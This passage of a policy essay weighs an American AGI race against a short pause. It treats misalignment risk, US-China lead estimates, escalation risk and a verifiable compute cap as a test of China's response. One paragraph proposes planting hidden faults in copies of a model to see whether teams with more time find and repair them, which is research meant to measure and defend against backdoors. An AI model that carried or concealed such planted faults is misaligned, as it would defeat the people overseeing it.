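The chance of nuclear escalation could change the verdict only for the third person, who already believes that racing makes war much more likely and that wars do lasting damage. Although both sides of the debate often bring up nuclear war, no forecast of escalation would change the verdict for the other two, because on most estimates escalation accounts for little of the total harm.

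Confidence in a large American lead supports a pause more than a sprint. If the lead is longer than about 16 months, as it would be near the top of the estimate in Astral Codex Ten, even the confident racer should prefer the six-month delay.

An essay in Lawfare seems to conclude the opposite. It compares the contest to a footrace and argues that a country with a large advantage should run, while two evenly matched countries should agree to cancel the race. Both conclusions are correct for the form of restraint they consider. The essay considers a joint cancellation that preserves the status quo, while the tables above assume a short delay that China ignores. Suppose the value gap is 0.67 and a future without AGI would be worth 0.7. Racing is worth 0.58 if the countries are level, which is worse than canceling, and 0.80 if the United States is seven months ahead, which is better.

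### What to study first

The value gap ranks highest, but no study could fully settle it because it depends partly on a moral judgment about life under a permanent dictatorship. Researchers could learn more about whether the first country to build AGI would dominate the others and whether a small group would end up controlling an American AGI. The second outcome is also partly a choice. If Congress and the courts kept real authority over an American project, the value gap would be larger and the case for racing stronger, so supporters of racing have as much reason as anyone to want those safeguards in place first.

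The added risk of misalignment should probably come first, because it is nearly as important and evidence can do more to change estimates of it. Forecasters could estimate the risk under racing and under a specified form of restraint, such as a six-month delay before AI takes over AI research, instead of estimating the total risk. Researchers could also plant hidden faults in several copies of a model, give some teams two months to find and repair them and other teams eight, and compare the results. If the extra months made no difference, the added risk would look smaller, unless eight months was also too short.

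Such experiments would use models that people can still understand, so they might miss the failures that matter most. Still, a result that moved the estimate of added risk from 3 points to 1 or to 5 would change the verdict for more people than a much better forecast of war would.

China's response deserves study next. The ranking gives it a value of zero only because the middle estimates already favor restraint. It can reverse the answer for anyone who leans modestly toward racing, and governments can test it more easily than most of the other inputs. The United States could offer a small, verifiable and temporary limit, such as a cap on the share of computing power that goes to AI research instead of customers, and see whether China matches it. Kokotajlo lists this kind of cap among the measures Washington could adopt now, and suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first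 and then invite China to follow. The United States would lose a few weeks of its lead if China refused, but if China accepted, both countries would get a first chance to practice inspections.

Better measurements of the lead mainly help people near the middle. They cost little, and several groups already publish them, but a month's difference in the lead rarely changes the verdict by itself. More forecasts of the total risk of war over Taiwan, from all causes, would help least. A forecast that compared the risk under racing with the risk under restraint would be more useful, though only the person worried about war would have to change policy because of it.
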